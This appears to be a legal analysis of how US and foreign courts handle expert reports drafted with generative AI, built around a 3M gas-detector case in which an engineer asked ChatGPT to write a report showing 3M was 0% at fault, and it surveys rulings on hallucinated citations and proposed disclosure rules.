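Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. The witness must be an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", and the opinion must help the jury. It must also rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

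An engineer who judged 3M's technician without reading the service invoices would lack sufficient facts. Comparing the invoices step by step with the manufacturer's manual might count as a reliable method, because a second engineer could repeat the comparison and check the result. The second engineer could not do that if the first had said only that the work looked fine to him.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court meant these factors as a guide rather than a checklist, and it later extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

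A court can also exclude an opinion because the data don't support it. Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) restates the rule from *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that an expert can't bridge the gap between the data and his opinion with "ipse dixit", meaning his own say-so. The experts in that case blamed an electrician's lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals, and relied on studies of infant mice that had received enormous doses. Those studies provided little evidence about a man with a much smaller exposure.

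Texas has its own, shorter Rule 702. The Texas Supreme Court read similar requirements into it in *du Pont v. Robinson* (1995), where a couple blamed a contaminated fungicide for damage to their pecan trees. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their expert, who hadn't ruled out other causes. Its factors resemble those in *Daubert* but also include how far the method depends on the expert's subjective interpretation and whether anyone uses it outside court. In *Gammill v. Jack Williams Chevrolet* (1998), the court applied the gap test to experts who rely on experience. It also held that a mechanical engineer isn't automatically qualified to testify about every kind of machine.

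### Who has to write the report

The federal discovery rules require an expert report "prepared and signed by the witness". The committee that wrote this requirement said in 1993 that lawyers may help with the report, and they often do. Judges object when the lawyer supplies the opinion as well as the wording. In *Manning v. Crockett* (1999), a federal judge in Illinois wrote that a lawyer can't invent an opinion and then ask the expert to sign it. In *Numatics v. Balluff* (2014), a federal judge in Michigan excluded a patent expert because the lawyers had largely written the report.

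The Texas discovery rules have no equivalent requirement. A judge can order an expert to put opinions in writing, but the rules don't specify who must draft them. An objection to who wrote the 3M report would therefore have had to rest on Texas Rule 702, and on whether the jury would be hearing Autenrieth's own specialist knowledge.

Autenrieth supplied the conclusion himself and had ChatGPT supply reasons for it, so ChatGPT's role also differed from that of a lawyer who ghostwrites an opinion. Using ChatGPT this way is arguably worse than ghostwriting under a test of method, because the judge examines the reasons rather than the conclusion.

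*Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026) makes the broadest case for exclusion. It argues that an expert can't simply "parrot" another expert and shouldn't be allowed to copy from a chatbot either. It cites *Shoraka v. Bank of America* (2023), in which a federal judge in California excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of paragraphs pasted from websites, with no AI involved. It concludes that courts should exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate the model's inner workings, which in its view is impossible for most language models.

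If an engineer checks each of ChatGPT's reasons against the invoices and the manual, and can defend them himself, it hardly matters how the model arrived at them. But an expert who can't do that is open to a strong objection on that point.

### A 172-page report in 72 hours

The closest match to the 3M report comes from *In re Celsius Network LLC* (2023), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, had proposed a settlement that valued its token at $0.25. A creditor who wanted at least $0.81 offered a report by Hussein Faraj, who had directed an AI system to write it. The 172-page report took 72 hours to produce.

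Faraj testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report. He spent longer reading his report than generating it. He hadn't looked at the sources it cited, and he didn't know what his team had done to review them. The report repeated a 92-word paragraph, got trading dates wrong and suggested considering governance rights that the token never had. Faraj had also developed the valuation method himself, and nobody had tested it.

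Judge Martin Glenn excluded the report because it was based on too few facts, no standards controlled the AI, and the method was unreliable. Drug and Device Law Blog gives a less specific reason, that AI wrote the report. A carefully checked AI draft might have survived Glenn's objections. Still, he started from the principle that an expert report reflects the expert's own knowledge and methods, and he pointed out that Faraj had not written this one.

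Glenn nevertheless allowed Faraj to testify in person. Faraj had no degrees but had worked with cryptocurrency for years and could speak knowledgeably about it. Glenn was deciding the facts himself, so there was no jury to confuse. Faraj also turned out to agree with the opposing expert on the questions that mattered.

The same compromise would have achieved little in Houston. Texas juries normally hear experts testify rather than read their reports, so Autenrieth could still have given the same opinions from the stand if the court had excluded only his report.

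### Checking a figure or a finished opinion

Some experts have used AI only to check their work. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a decision of Saratoga County Surrogate's Court in New York, a man accused his aunt of keeping a house in the Bahamas in his trust when she should have sold it. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the house in 2004 and put $250,000 into an index fund. He checked the calculation with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. At the hearing he couldn't remember what he had typed, and he couldn't say what sources Copilot had used or how it worked.

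Judge Jonathan Schopf himself asked Copilot the same question on three court computers and got $948,209.63, $949,070.97 and a little over $951,000. He thought that any variation cast doubt on the use of such figures in court. The answers differ by only about 0.3%, and Ranson's calculation had much bigger problems. It began more than three years before the trust owned the house, and it left out the $485,000 the house sold for. A better objection to Copilot is that an index fund's past returns are public, so a spreadsheet would have given one figure that anyone could check.

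Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended having experts verify them. That is sensible advice, but asking a chatbot about its own reliability doesn't test how reliable it is.

In *Weber*, Schopf admitted Ranson's reports over an objection and later did not believe them, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. His remarks on Copilot didn't affect the result. Lawyers often wrongly cite the case as one of exclusion. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, for example, says the court threw out the valuation.

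He did add a rule for later cases. Lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and the court should hold a hearing on whether the relevant field accepts the method, which is New York's alternative to the *Daubert* test. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates with a spreadsheet probably has to show it, the post argues, and an expert who asks a chatbot has to show the queries for the same reason. (A proposed federal Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses.)

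An expert who used ChatGPT as a check fared better in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. Joseph Ferlito was hanging up a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, when its head came off and hit him in the face. His expert, Mark Lehnert, had no engineering degree but had long designed power tools and held more than a dozen patents. Lehnert wrote that the maker should have fixed the head to the handle with a metal pin, and pointed to other mauls that had one. After finishing the report, he asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head and was "quite amazed" that it agreed with him.

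Judge Gary Brown allowed Lehnert to testify. He accepted Lehnert's evidence that the opinion came from experience and that Lehnert used ChatGPT only afterwards, though the ruling mentions no chat log that would confirm the order. ChatGPT's agreement was weak support, but Lehnert didn't need it because he could point to the competing mauls. Brown also quoted an older precedent that courts should generally resolve doubts about an expert's usefulness in favour of admission. That approach is in some tension with the 2023 amendment, and a stricter judge might have asked for more evidence.

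A court can exclude an expert's opinion because the expert can't explain a tool's output, even if the tool hasn't invented anything. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes *Jackson v. NuVasive*, in which a damages expert assessed eight patents with two software tools. He couldn't explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores. He understood the other, IPLytics, but gave equal weight to all its inputs, including the number of inventors on a patent, without any reason to think they reflected the patent's value. A federal judge in Delaware excluded his testimony in March 2025. The equal weights resemble the 0% figure in the 3M case because each expert could say where the number came from but not why it was right.

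### Invented sources

Judges have been toughest on hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that language models present as real. The best-known ruling is *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, which concerned a state law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). The state's expert, Jeff Hancock, is a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. He had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third.

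Hancock promptly admitted the errors and stood by the points the false citations were supposed to support. Judge Laura Provinzino believed the mistake was innocent and didn't dispute his qualifications. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing false sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She excluded the whole declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. She was troubled that he normally used software to check citations in his academic articles but hadn't done so for a court.

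*Kohls* is weaker authority on Rule 702 than its fame suggests. The state had filed the declaration at an early stage, when the rules of evidence are looser, and Provinzino declined to do a full *Daubert* analysis. She mainly decided whether she could trust the declaration. She also said she didn't fault Hancock for using AI in research.

Other courts have responded more mildly. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's side used the company's chatbot, Claude, to format citations for an expert's declaration. Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in California struck the one paragraph that relied on the citation and said the error also damaged the credibility of the rest of the declaration.

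The most lenient decision concerned a toxicologist named Sawyer, who testified for the plaintiffs in litigation over contaminated blood-pressure drugs. His report had ten false citations, which the plaintiffs called slips in the background section. The defendants replied that Sawyer had first sworn to reading the articles, including one dated 2027, and to taking wording directly from them. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes, allowed the opinion in September 2025 because he found that Sawyer had otherwise used a reliable scientific method. The defendants could cross-examine Sawyer about the false sources and might be entitled to recover their costs.

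The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reports that the defendants appealed, but the district judge ended the case on other grounds and never reviewed the decision. If the defendants were right about what Sawyer said under oath, this conduct was worse than Hancock's but had a milder consequence.

The newest exclusion involved both false citations and doubts about authorship. According to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026), a nurse claims that the Army court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. She sued the seller, Outliers, in federal court in Tacoma. In February 2026 Judge Tiffany Cartwright listed the false citations in filings by the nurse's lawyer and in two expert reports. One report cited a real article on distinguishing similar drugs but gave the wrong author, journal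 and year.

The second expert's report had the same errors. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistakes independently, so Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had been heavily involved in drafting both reports. In *Ledoux v. Outliers, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), she warned that such involvement can endanger experts' independence. The lawyer later admitted that she had helped prepare expert reports and that two AI tools had produced the citations. In July Cartwright fined her $3,000 and required her to certify in later filings that she had checked every citation herself, according to *Federal Court* (2026) on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog.

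On 18 August, eight days after the verdict against 3M, Cartwright excluded an expert whose report the nurse had submitted to keep her case from being dismissed. She held that his invented citations made his opinion unreliable under Rule 702. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, the nurse didn't have enough evidence to go to trial without him, so Cartwright permanently dismissed her claims.

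### What the admitted opinions had in common

| Case | What AI did | Support for the opinion without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius, 2023 | Wrote the report | Little in the report, but the expert had relevant experience | Report excluded, live testimony admitted |
| Weber, 2024 | Checked a damages figure | Weak, because the calculation had other serious errors | Admitted, then disbelieved |
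| Kohls, January 2025 | Helped draft a declaration and invented sources | Probably strong | Excluded |
| NuVasive, March 2025 | Scored patents | None that the judge accepted | Excluded |
| Ferlito, April 2025 | Agreed with a finished opinion | Experience and competing products | Admitted |
| Sawyer's report, September 2025 | Searched the literature and invented sources | Adequate, in Vanaskie's view | Admitted |
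| LeDoux, August 2026 | Invented sources | Not enough for the judge to find it reliable | Excluded |

The order in which Lehnert worked helped him, but it doesn't explain every ruling. Ranson also used a chatbot as a check, but the judge still distrusted the result, partly because Ranson couldn't reconstruct what he had done. Sawyer's case shows that failure to verify doesn't always lead to exclusion either. The test that best fits most of these rulings is whether the expert could still defend the opinion without anything the AI had contributed. Lehnert could, and Vanaskie thought Sawyer could.

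*Kohls* is the clearest exception. Hancock probably could have defended his views on deepfakes without GPT-4o, but Provinzino excluded him because he had sworn to something false. These are also only seven rulings, by trial-level judges at different stages of very different cases, and none binds a Texas court.

Expert testimony may fit the *Daubert* factors better when the expert uses a language model as a measuring instrument. In a copyright case in San Francisco, authors say their expert used one to test whether an AI model memorises writers' works and styles, and in August they argued against excluding him (Mealey's' *Authors* (2026)). Someone could run such a test again and count its mistakes, which isn't possible with a single draft about whether a technician had done enough.

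### Could a judge have excluded the Watson Grinding report?

If 3M had called Autenrieth to testify, the plaintiffs' best objection would have been that he started with a conclusion, because his first prompt gave ChatGPT one and asked for the report. In *Claar v. Burlington Northern* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected experts who had decided what made railway workers ill before reading the research. The court said that reaching a firm conclusion and then looking for support is the opposite of the scientific method.

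The plaintiffs could also have challenged Autenrieth's qualifications. *Gammill* requires an engineer to know about the equipment in question, and he had asked ChatGPT what he was looking at in photographs of gas detectors. They could have argued under *Robinson* that his judgement of the technician was largely subjective and that he had prepared it only for the lawsuit, and, as in *Celsius*, that no standards controlled what the AI wrote.

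3M could have reasonably defended Autenrieth's testimony. The invoices and the broken connection were real, and an engineer who knows how service contractors work can say whether a written warning is normal practice. Texas lets experts give opinions on mixed questions of fact and law, such as whether someone took proper care, if they apply the right legal standard. The experts in *Claar* admitted that they couldn't identify the cause without reading the research, whereas Autenrieth might have said that the invoices and his experience were enough. 3M could also have argued that excluding experts for partisanship alone would keep most paid experts from testifying.

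The court would have been right to exclude the 0% figure even if Autenrieth was correct that 3M's technician had done nothing wrong, because the gap between the data and his opinion was clearly too wide under *Joiner*. But he had already cut the claim from his report, so excluding it would mainly have stopped him from raising it again on the stand.

The expert's opinion on the technician's work is harder to rule on. A sensible judge would have held a hearing without the jury, put the report aside and asked him to explain, from the invoices and trade practice, why a written note was enough and what would have changed his mind. If he could answer both questions, the jury could hear him and the plaintiffs could use the prompts in cross-examination. If he could only repeat the report, the judge should have excluded the opinion. A Texas judge would probably have admitted it unless he did badly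 at the hearing, and an appeals court would probably have upheld either decision, since it defers to the trial judge on these rulings.

Excluding its expert would have hurt 3M less than exclusion hurt the nurse in Tacoma, who had to prove her claims and needed an expert to do it. 3M didn't have to prove that its technicians were careful, so it could have relied on the invoices and its own employees at trial, though at a disadvantage.

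The plaintiffs may also have been better off with Autenrieth testifying. If they had moved to exclude him, 3M might have asked for time to find a replacement. That happened in *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care* in Utah, where an expert's use of ChatGPT came out at his deposition. Dyer and colleagues report that the side that had hired him immediately asked to substitute another expert. The case ended in September 2025 before the judge ruled on that request or the motion to exclude him. A judge normally considers exclusion only when one side asks for it, so a flawed report can go unchallenged because its flaws help the other side.

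### Why an ordered conclusion is harder to catch than a false source

An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes without knowing anything about toxicology or gas detection. If the article doesn't exist, the sworn document indisputably contains a false statement. The defendants in the Tacoma case put ten of one expert's bad citations in a table for the judge to compare with the real articles.

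A report written to support a requested conclusion may contain no false statements but say too little about the facts that hurt 3M. To show that imbalance, the plaintiffs need their own expert who has read the same files. The judge then has two engineers who disagree about what a careful technician does, which is usually a reason to let the jury hear both.

The plaintiffs had better evidence than that because they had the log of Autenrieth's ChatGPT prompts. Without it, they could hardly have made the argument from *Claar*, and a judge would have had little reason to treat him differently from any other defence expert.

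The remedies judges have ordered for hallucinations wouldn't have helped either. Autenrieth could have checked every source and truthfully signed the certification that Cartwright required of the lawyer in Tacoma, and the report would still have begun with an instruction to show that 3M was 0% at fault.

Courts have also been able to treat false citations as a warning sign, because an expert can't have read an article that doesn't exist. As language models get better at finding real sources, lawyers will see fewer false citations, even if experts read no more carefully. A report like Faraj's could then reach a judge with accurate dates, no repeated paragraphs and genuine references, and the expert might still have spent longer reading it than generating it.

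## Which rules on experts' use of AI would have caught this case

No Texas rule of discovery or evidence specifically required Autenrieth to say that he had used ChatGPT. Courts and rule-makers elsewhere have been writing such requirements, and the 3M report is a hard test for them because nobody has reported any invented sources in it. A rule could have stopped him from producing the report the way he did, or exposed his prompts even if the plaintiffs' lawyers had never noticed a suspicious exhibit.

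### Proposed Federal Rule 707

The best-known American proposal, Rule 707, would not have caught this case because it covers only AI output that a party offers in evidence without an expert. It would apply the reliability test in Rule 702 to that output. The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026, according to a timeline in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

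On 7 May 2026 the committee that drafts federal evidence rules decided not to move the proposed rule forward. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that commenters disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve yet, and that most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Committee members preferred a new version, limited to AI, that would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. That version would need another round of public comment, and the committee wanted to hear from technical specialists first.

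Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the proposed rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

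Rule 707 wouldn't have covered Autenrieth's report even if it were in force and Texas had copied it. Furman points out that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, so the new rule deals only with AI output offered without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his view that American evidence rules are otherwise mostly adequate.

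If 3M had tried to show jurors ChatGPT's first draft without an expert witness, Rule 707 would almost certainly have kept it out. 3M would have had to prove that ChatGPT reliably judges whether a gas-detector technician took proper care, and it's hard to imagine a test that could prove that. Once an engineer signs the same text, it becomes an expert's opinion and has a fair chance of being admitted. The drafters made this distinction because lawyers can cross-examine an engineer but not ChatGPT. In Houston the cross-examination worked, but only because the plaintiffs already had the log.

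The rule might have restricted the plaintiffs, because ChatGPT's comment that "0% responsible" wasn't an engineering conclusion is itself an AI system's opinion on a technical question. The plaintiffs could have used the comment to show why Autenrieth deleted the sentence, but they would probably have needed their own expert to use it as proof that ChatGPT was right.

### Permission in New South Wales

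The Supreme Court of New South Wales has the strictest rule. Since February 2025, its practice note on generative AI has forbidden using the technology "to draft or prepare the content of an expert report" without the court's permission. The state's other courts apply the same words, which appear in the Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*. The Local Court adopted the note in January 2026. *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, a guide by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, ranks these requirements among the most cautious in the world. According to the guide, spelling correction, transcription and ordinary web searches don't count as generative AI.

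An expert who wants permission to use AI must tell the court what the benefit would be and which documents the program would receive. If the court agrees, the expert must identify the parts of the report that relied on AI and attach a record of how it was used, including any prompts.

Under this rule, Autenrieth would have had to apply for permission before he typed his first prompt. A judge would have been very unlikely to approve a request to have ChatGPT show that 3M was 0% at fault. If he had asked for a more limited use, such as help writing up his notes, the plaintiffs would have received the prompts with the report. If he had used ChatGPT without permission, they could have objected to the breach without having to prove that his method was unreliable.

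He could also hardly have claimed not to know the rules. Practice Source's *NSW Supreme Court Practice Note on AI & Litigation* quotes the requirement that lawyers draw the note to experts' attention when instructing them. New South Wales has also amended its code of conduct for expert witnesses to deal with AI, according to By Lawyers, a publisher of legal guides.

The rule's drawback is that "prepare the content" is broad. It may well cover Autenrieth's request for criticism from the point of view of a plaintiffs' lawyer, which was probably the most useful thing he did with ChatGPT. An expert who needs a judge's permission to ask for criticism will usually not ask. In November 2025 the state's chief justice, Andrew Bell, announced a review of the note, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025).

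### Declarations in England, Australia and the United States

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises the government and judges on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that people should have to declare any use of AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports. The council wants this done through a practice direction, which supplements the court rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The council can only recommend this, but a judge has already told expert witnesses to be transparent about AI, according to Jacqueline So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026).

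The Civil Justice Council had explained its reasoning earlier in the year in an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The council proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in documents setting out a claim or defence if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. It worried that a declaration would lead to more questions and delay, and that AI is becoming so common in legal software that people may soon struggle to say when they have used it. It wanted declarations mainly where AI had generated evidence for the court to rely on.

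An expert also signs the report and takes responsibility for it. But courts trust an expert report more than a lawyer's argument, and Autenrieth's first prompt asked for an argument in the form of an expert report.

Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation on Use of AI* says the interim report proposed that experts explain how they had used AI. How much this would have exposed in Houston depends on how much explanation a court expects. The statement "I used ChatGPT to assist with drafting" would have been true and would at least have prompted the plaintiffs to ask for the log, but it would not have revealed the 0%. English experts must already state the substance of the instructions on which they wrote the report, but this covers the lawyers' instructions to the expert and probably not the expert's instructions to a chatbot. Extending the requirement to chatbot instructions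 would be a small change and would have exposed the first prompt.

The Federal Court of Australia treats affidavits and expert reports as an area of heightened risk, according to Policai's *Federal Court GPN-AI Practice Note*, an unofficial summary. The court expects anyone who prepares written submissions or similar documents to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the argument. Even if it expected the same check from experts, Autenrieth could have done it without changing his conclusion.

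Some American courts require declarations too, but usually for papers that lawyers file. The Civil Justice Council cites the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, where a brief written with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page". It also cites a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania who wants to know which portions AI generated, which tool the lawyer used and how. The Pennsylvania order would reveal more if it applied to experts. But the parties normally send expert reports to each other without filing them, so an order about filed papers may not cover them. The New York judge in *Weber* extended a duty of disclosure to expert evidence, though only in a trial-level ruling.

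### Ontario and the wording of the question

Ontario's draft rules come closest to describing what went wrong in the 3M report. Peter Lauwers, an appeal judge who chairs the province's Civil Rules Committee, worries that the way a question is framed can bias the answer. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), he says that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with colleagues' gives a materially different result from asking about the employee's *lack* of productivity.

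Under the draft, a judge could require a party that offers AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the result is reliable. Nobody would have an automatic right to see the prompts, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. But withholding them would be risky because, in Lauwers' words, "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence". That seems a sensible compromise. 3M could have withheld the log and risked losing its expert, or produced it and let him explain the first prompt.

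This part of the draft is weak because it covers only AI use that a party admits. A second part presumes that AI content a party has hidden is inadmissible. Lauwers' committee was thinking of fake recordings, but if the final wording is as broad as the summary, a lawyer could try to use it against an expert report that a chatbot had mostly written. Judges might hesitate to apply it that way, because it would exclude sound opinions as well as bad ones. The committee has sent its proposals to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised wording in November 2026.

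### What 3M's lawyers and the engineer owed

Rules that don't mention AI could also have mattered. Texas lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, and they must take reasonable care that their nonlawyer assistants act consistently with the lawyers' own duties. It's unclear how far the second duty extends to an expert witness. A lawyer has to supervise a paralegal closely, but supervising an expert closely enough to control the opinion damages that opinion, as the judge in Tacoma warned.

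Lawyers can ask an expert how he wrote his report without interfering with his independence. If 3M's lawyers had asked Autenrieth whether he had used AI, and then asked to see the first prompt, they would have known about the problem before the plaintiffs did. He typed that prompt only 34 days before the trial opened, so they would have had little time to act, but they might have found another expert or had him start again from the service records. This check protects the client more reliably than it protects the court, because a less scrupulous lawyer would have told him to word his prompts more carefully.

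No published account reports an allegation that 3M's lawyers knew about the prompts, wrote them or broke a professional rule. The accounts also do not mention a complaint against Autenrieth to an engineering board.

Engineers' codes deal more directly than most AI rules with an expert who asks for a particular conclusion. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to be "objective and truthful" in reports and testimony and to include all relevant information. Texas's rules for licensed engineers forbid statements that tend to create a misleading impression. An engineer who asks for a report showing 0% fault, and then signs whatever comes back, would have trouble complying with either. But Autenrieth says that he changed what he disagreed with and that the opinions were his own. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that the finished report left out something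 important or misled its readers. Licensing boards also act only after the event, if they act at all.

The society's ethics board considered a related case in 2024, about an engineer who had AI software draft a technical report for a client. The board accepted the drafting because the engineer was qualified in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly. It objected that he had put the client's private information into the software without permission. It also concluded that he had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. On that reasoning, an engineer could have a chatbot draft nearly a whole report and not disclose it, provided that he really checked the text. Testimony calls for a stricter standard, because the other side and the jury have no contract with the engineer.

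### Case files in a public chatbot

Autenrieth gave ChatGPT files from the case, which raises a separate problem of confidentiality. Courts often issue protective orders that limit who may see the documents each side hands over, and uploading such a document to a public chatbot can amount to giving it to an outsider. Depending on the account and its settings, the provider may also use the text for training. New South Wales forbids entering several kinds of restricted material into AI programs, except under conditions that keep it contained. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NSW Government Gazette, 2025) includes in this category documents that a party obtained by subpoena or under compulsion in the case.

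It is unknown whether Autenrieth broke any such restriction. The accounts of the trial don't mention an accusation by the plaintiffs that he did, a protective order, or the type of ChatGPT account he used. Some of the files he would most likely have used were harmless to share, since the safety board's report is public and 3M could agree to the use of its own invoices. Records from Watson Grinding or the plaintiffs would be more sensitive.

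A confidentiality rule might have kept him from using ChatGPT, but it would not have barred him from asking for 0% fault. He could have lawfully uploaded everything to a secure, private version of the same language model and made the request in the same words.

### What careful experts are advised to do

The usual advice is to form the opinion before using AI, check everything it produces, keep a record, and settle the terms with the client in advance. Forming the opinion first matters most here. In *Ferlito*, it helped the expert that he had finished his opinion before he consulted ChatGPT.

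Lauwers supports this advice with a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Wilbur describes as showing that people who start with AI often can't explain the answer minutes later. He says he has seen the same in lawyers when judges press them. The study is weaker support than that suggests. Its 54 participants wrote short essays, and its most striking result was that most ChatGPT users couldn't quote a sentence from what they had just written. An expert who has spent weeks on a report should do much better. The better reason for experts to write down their opinion first is that everyone can then compare it with the chatbot's draft.

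If Autenrieth had spent half a day writing a dated note of his own opinion, it would have cost $1,900 at his rate, a little over 2% of the reported bill. He could still have written "0%", but he would have had to write down how he reached that figure.

Checking the output would have helped less, unless he had also gone back to the service records with the opposite conclusion in mind.

Greenberg Traurig advises the lawyer and the expert to agree on terms covering which tasks the AI tool may perform, what information may go into it, who on the expert's team may use it, how they will keep the records and how the expert will verify the results. The firm warns that a general permission to use assistants or software may not cover AI. 3M and Autenrieth could have agreed on all of this and still ended up with the same first prompt, unless the list of tasks ruled it out. A better contract would also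 bar the expert from telling the chatbot what to conclude.

The two sides can also make their own agreement. The agreement in the Connecticut case about Shell didn't mention AI. A sentence in it saying whether prompts count as drafts could have spared both sides most of a year of argument. Minerva26 now advises lawyers to draft such agreements with the November ruling in mind.

### Whether disclosure rules teach experts to hide

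The obvious objection to all these rules is that they put honest experts at a disadvantage. An expert who discloses that he used ChatGPT invites hostile questions that he could probably have avoided by saying nothing. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side will find out, he does better on average by hiding it, unless getting caught would be more than five times as bad as admitting it.

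Heavier penalties are only part of the answer. Courts can also make undisclosed AI use more likely to be detected. Lawyers can ask every expert under oath whether and how AI helped with the report, and the possibility of a perjury charge makes that question much more effective than guessing from prose style. The other approach is to make AI use easier to admit. If most experts declare some use, declaring it stops being embarrassing, and lawyers can move on to asking what the expert requested from the AI. England's proposal would help with this. New South Wales may have made admission harder, because an expert there who used AI without permission has to admit breaking the rules.

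But if every report carries the same routine declaration about AI, nobody learns anything from it. A useful declaration would have to state whether AI drafted any of the opinions and what instructions it was given about the conclusion.

Deletion is harder to prevent. Even where an expert had a duty to keep the log, the other side may have to prove that it existed and why it disappeared. Some chatbots also have a temporary mode that keeps no lasting history. A better rule requires the expert to attach the record, as New South Wales does when it grants permission. A missing record is then a breach, so the court doesn't need to decide whether somebody deleted it on purpose. An expert can still evade this rule by denying that he used AI, and the only safeguard against that is the question under oath.

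Experts who expect opponents to read their prompts will word them more carefully, some only for appearances. Balani and Panda's findings on neutral instructions suggest that even a neutral question asked for appearances could produce a fairer draft, though less reliably if the files the expert uploads show which side hired him.
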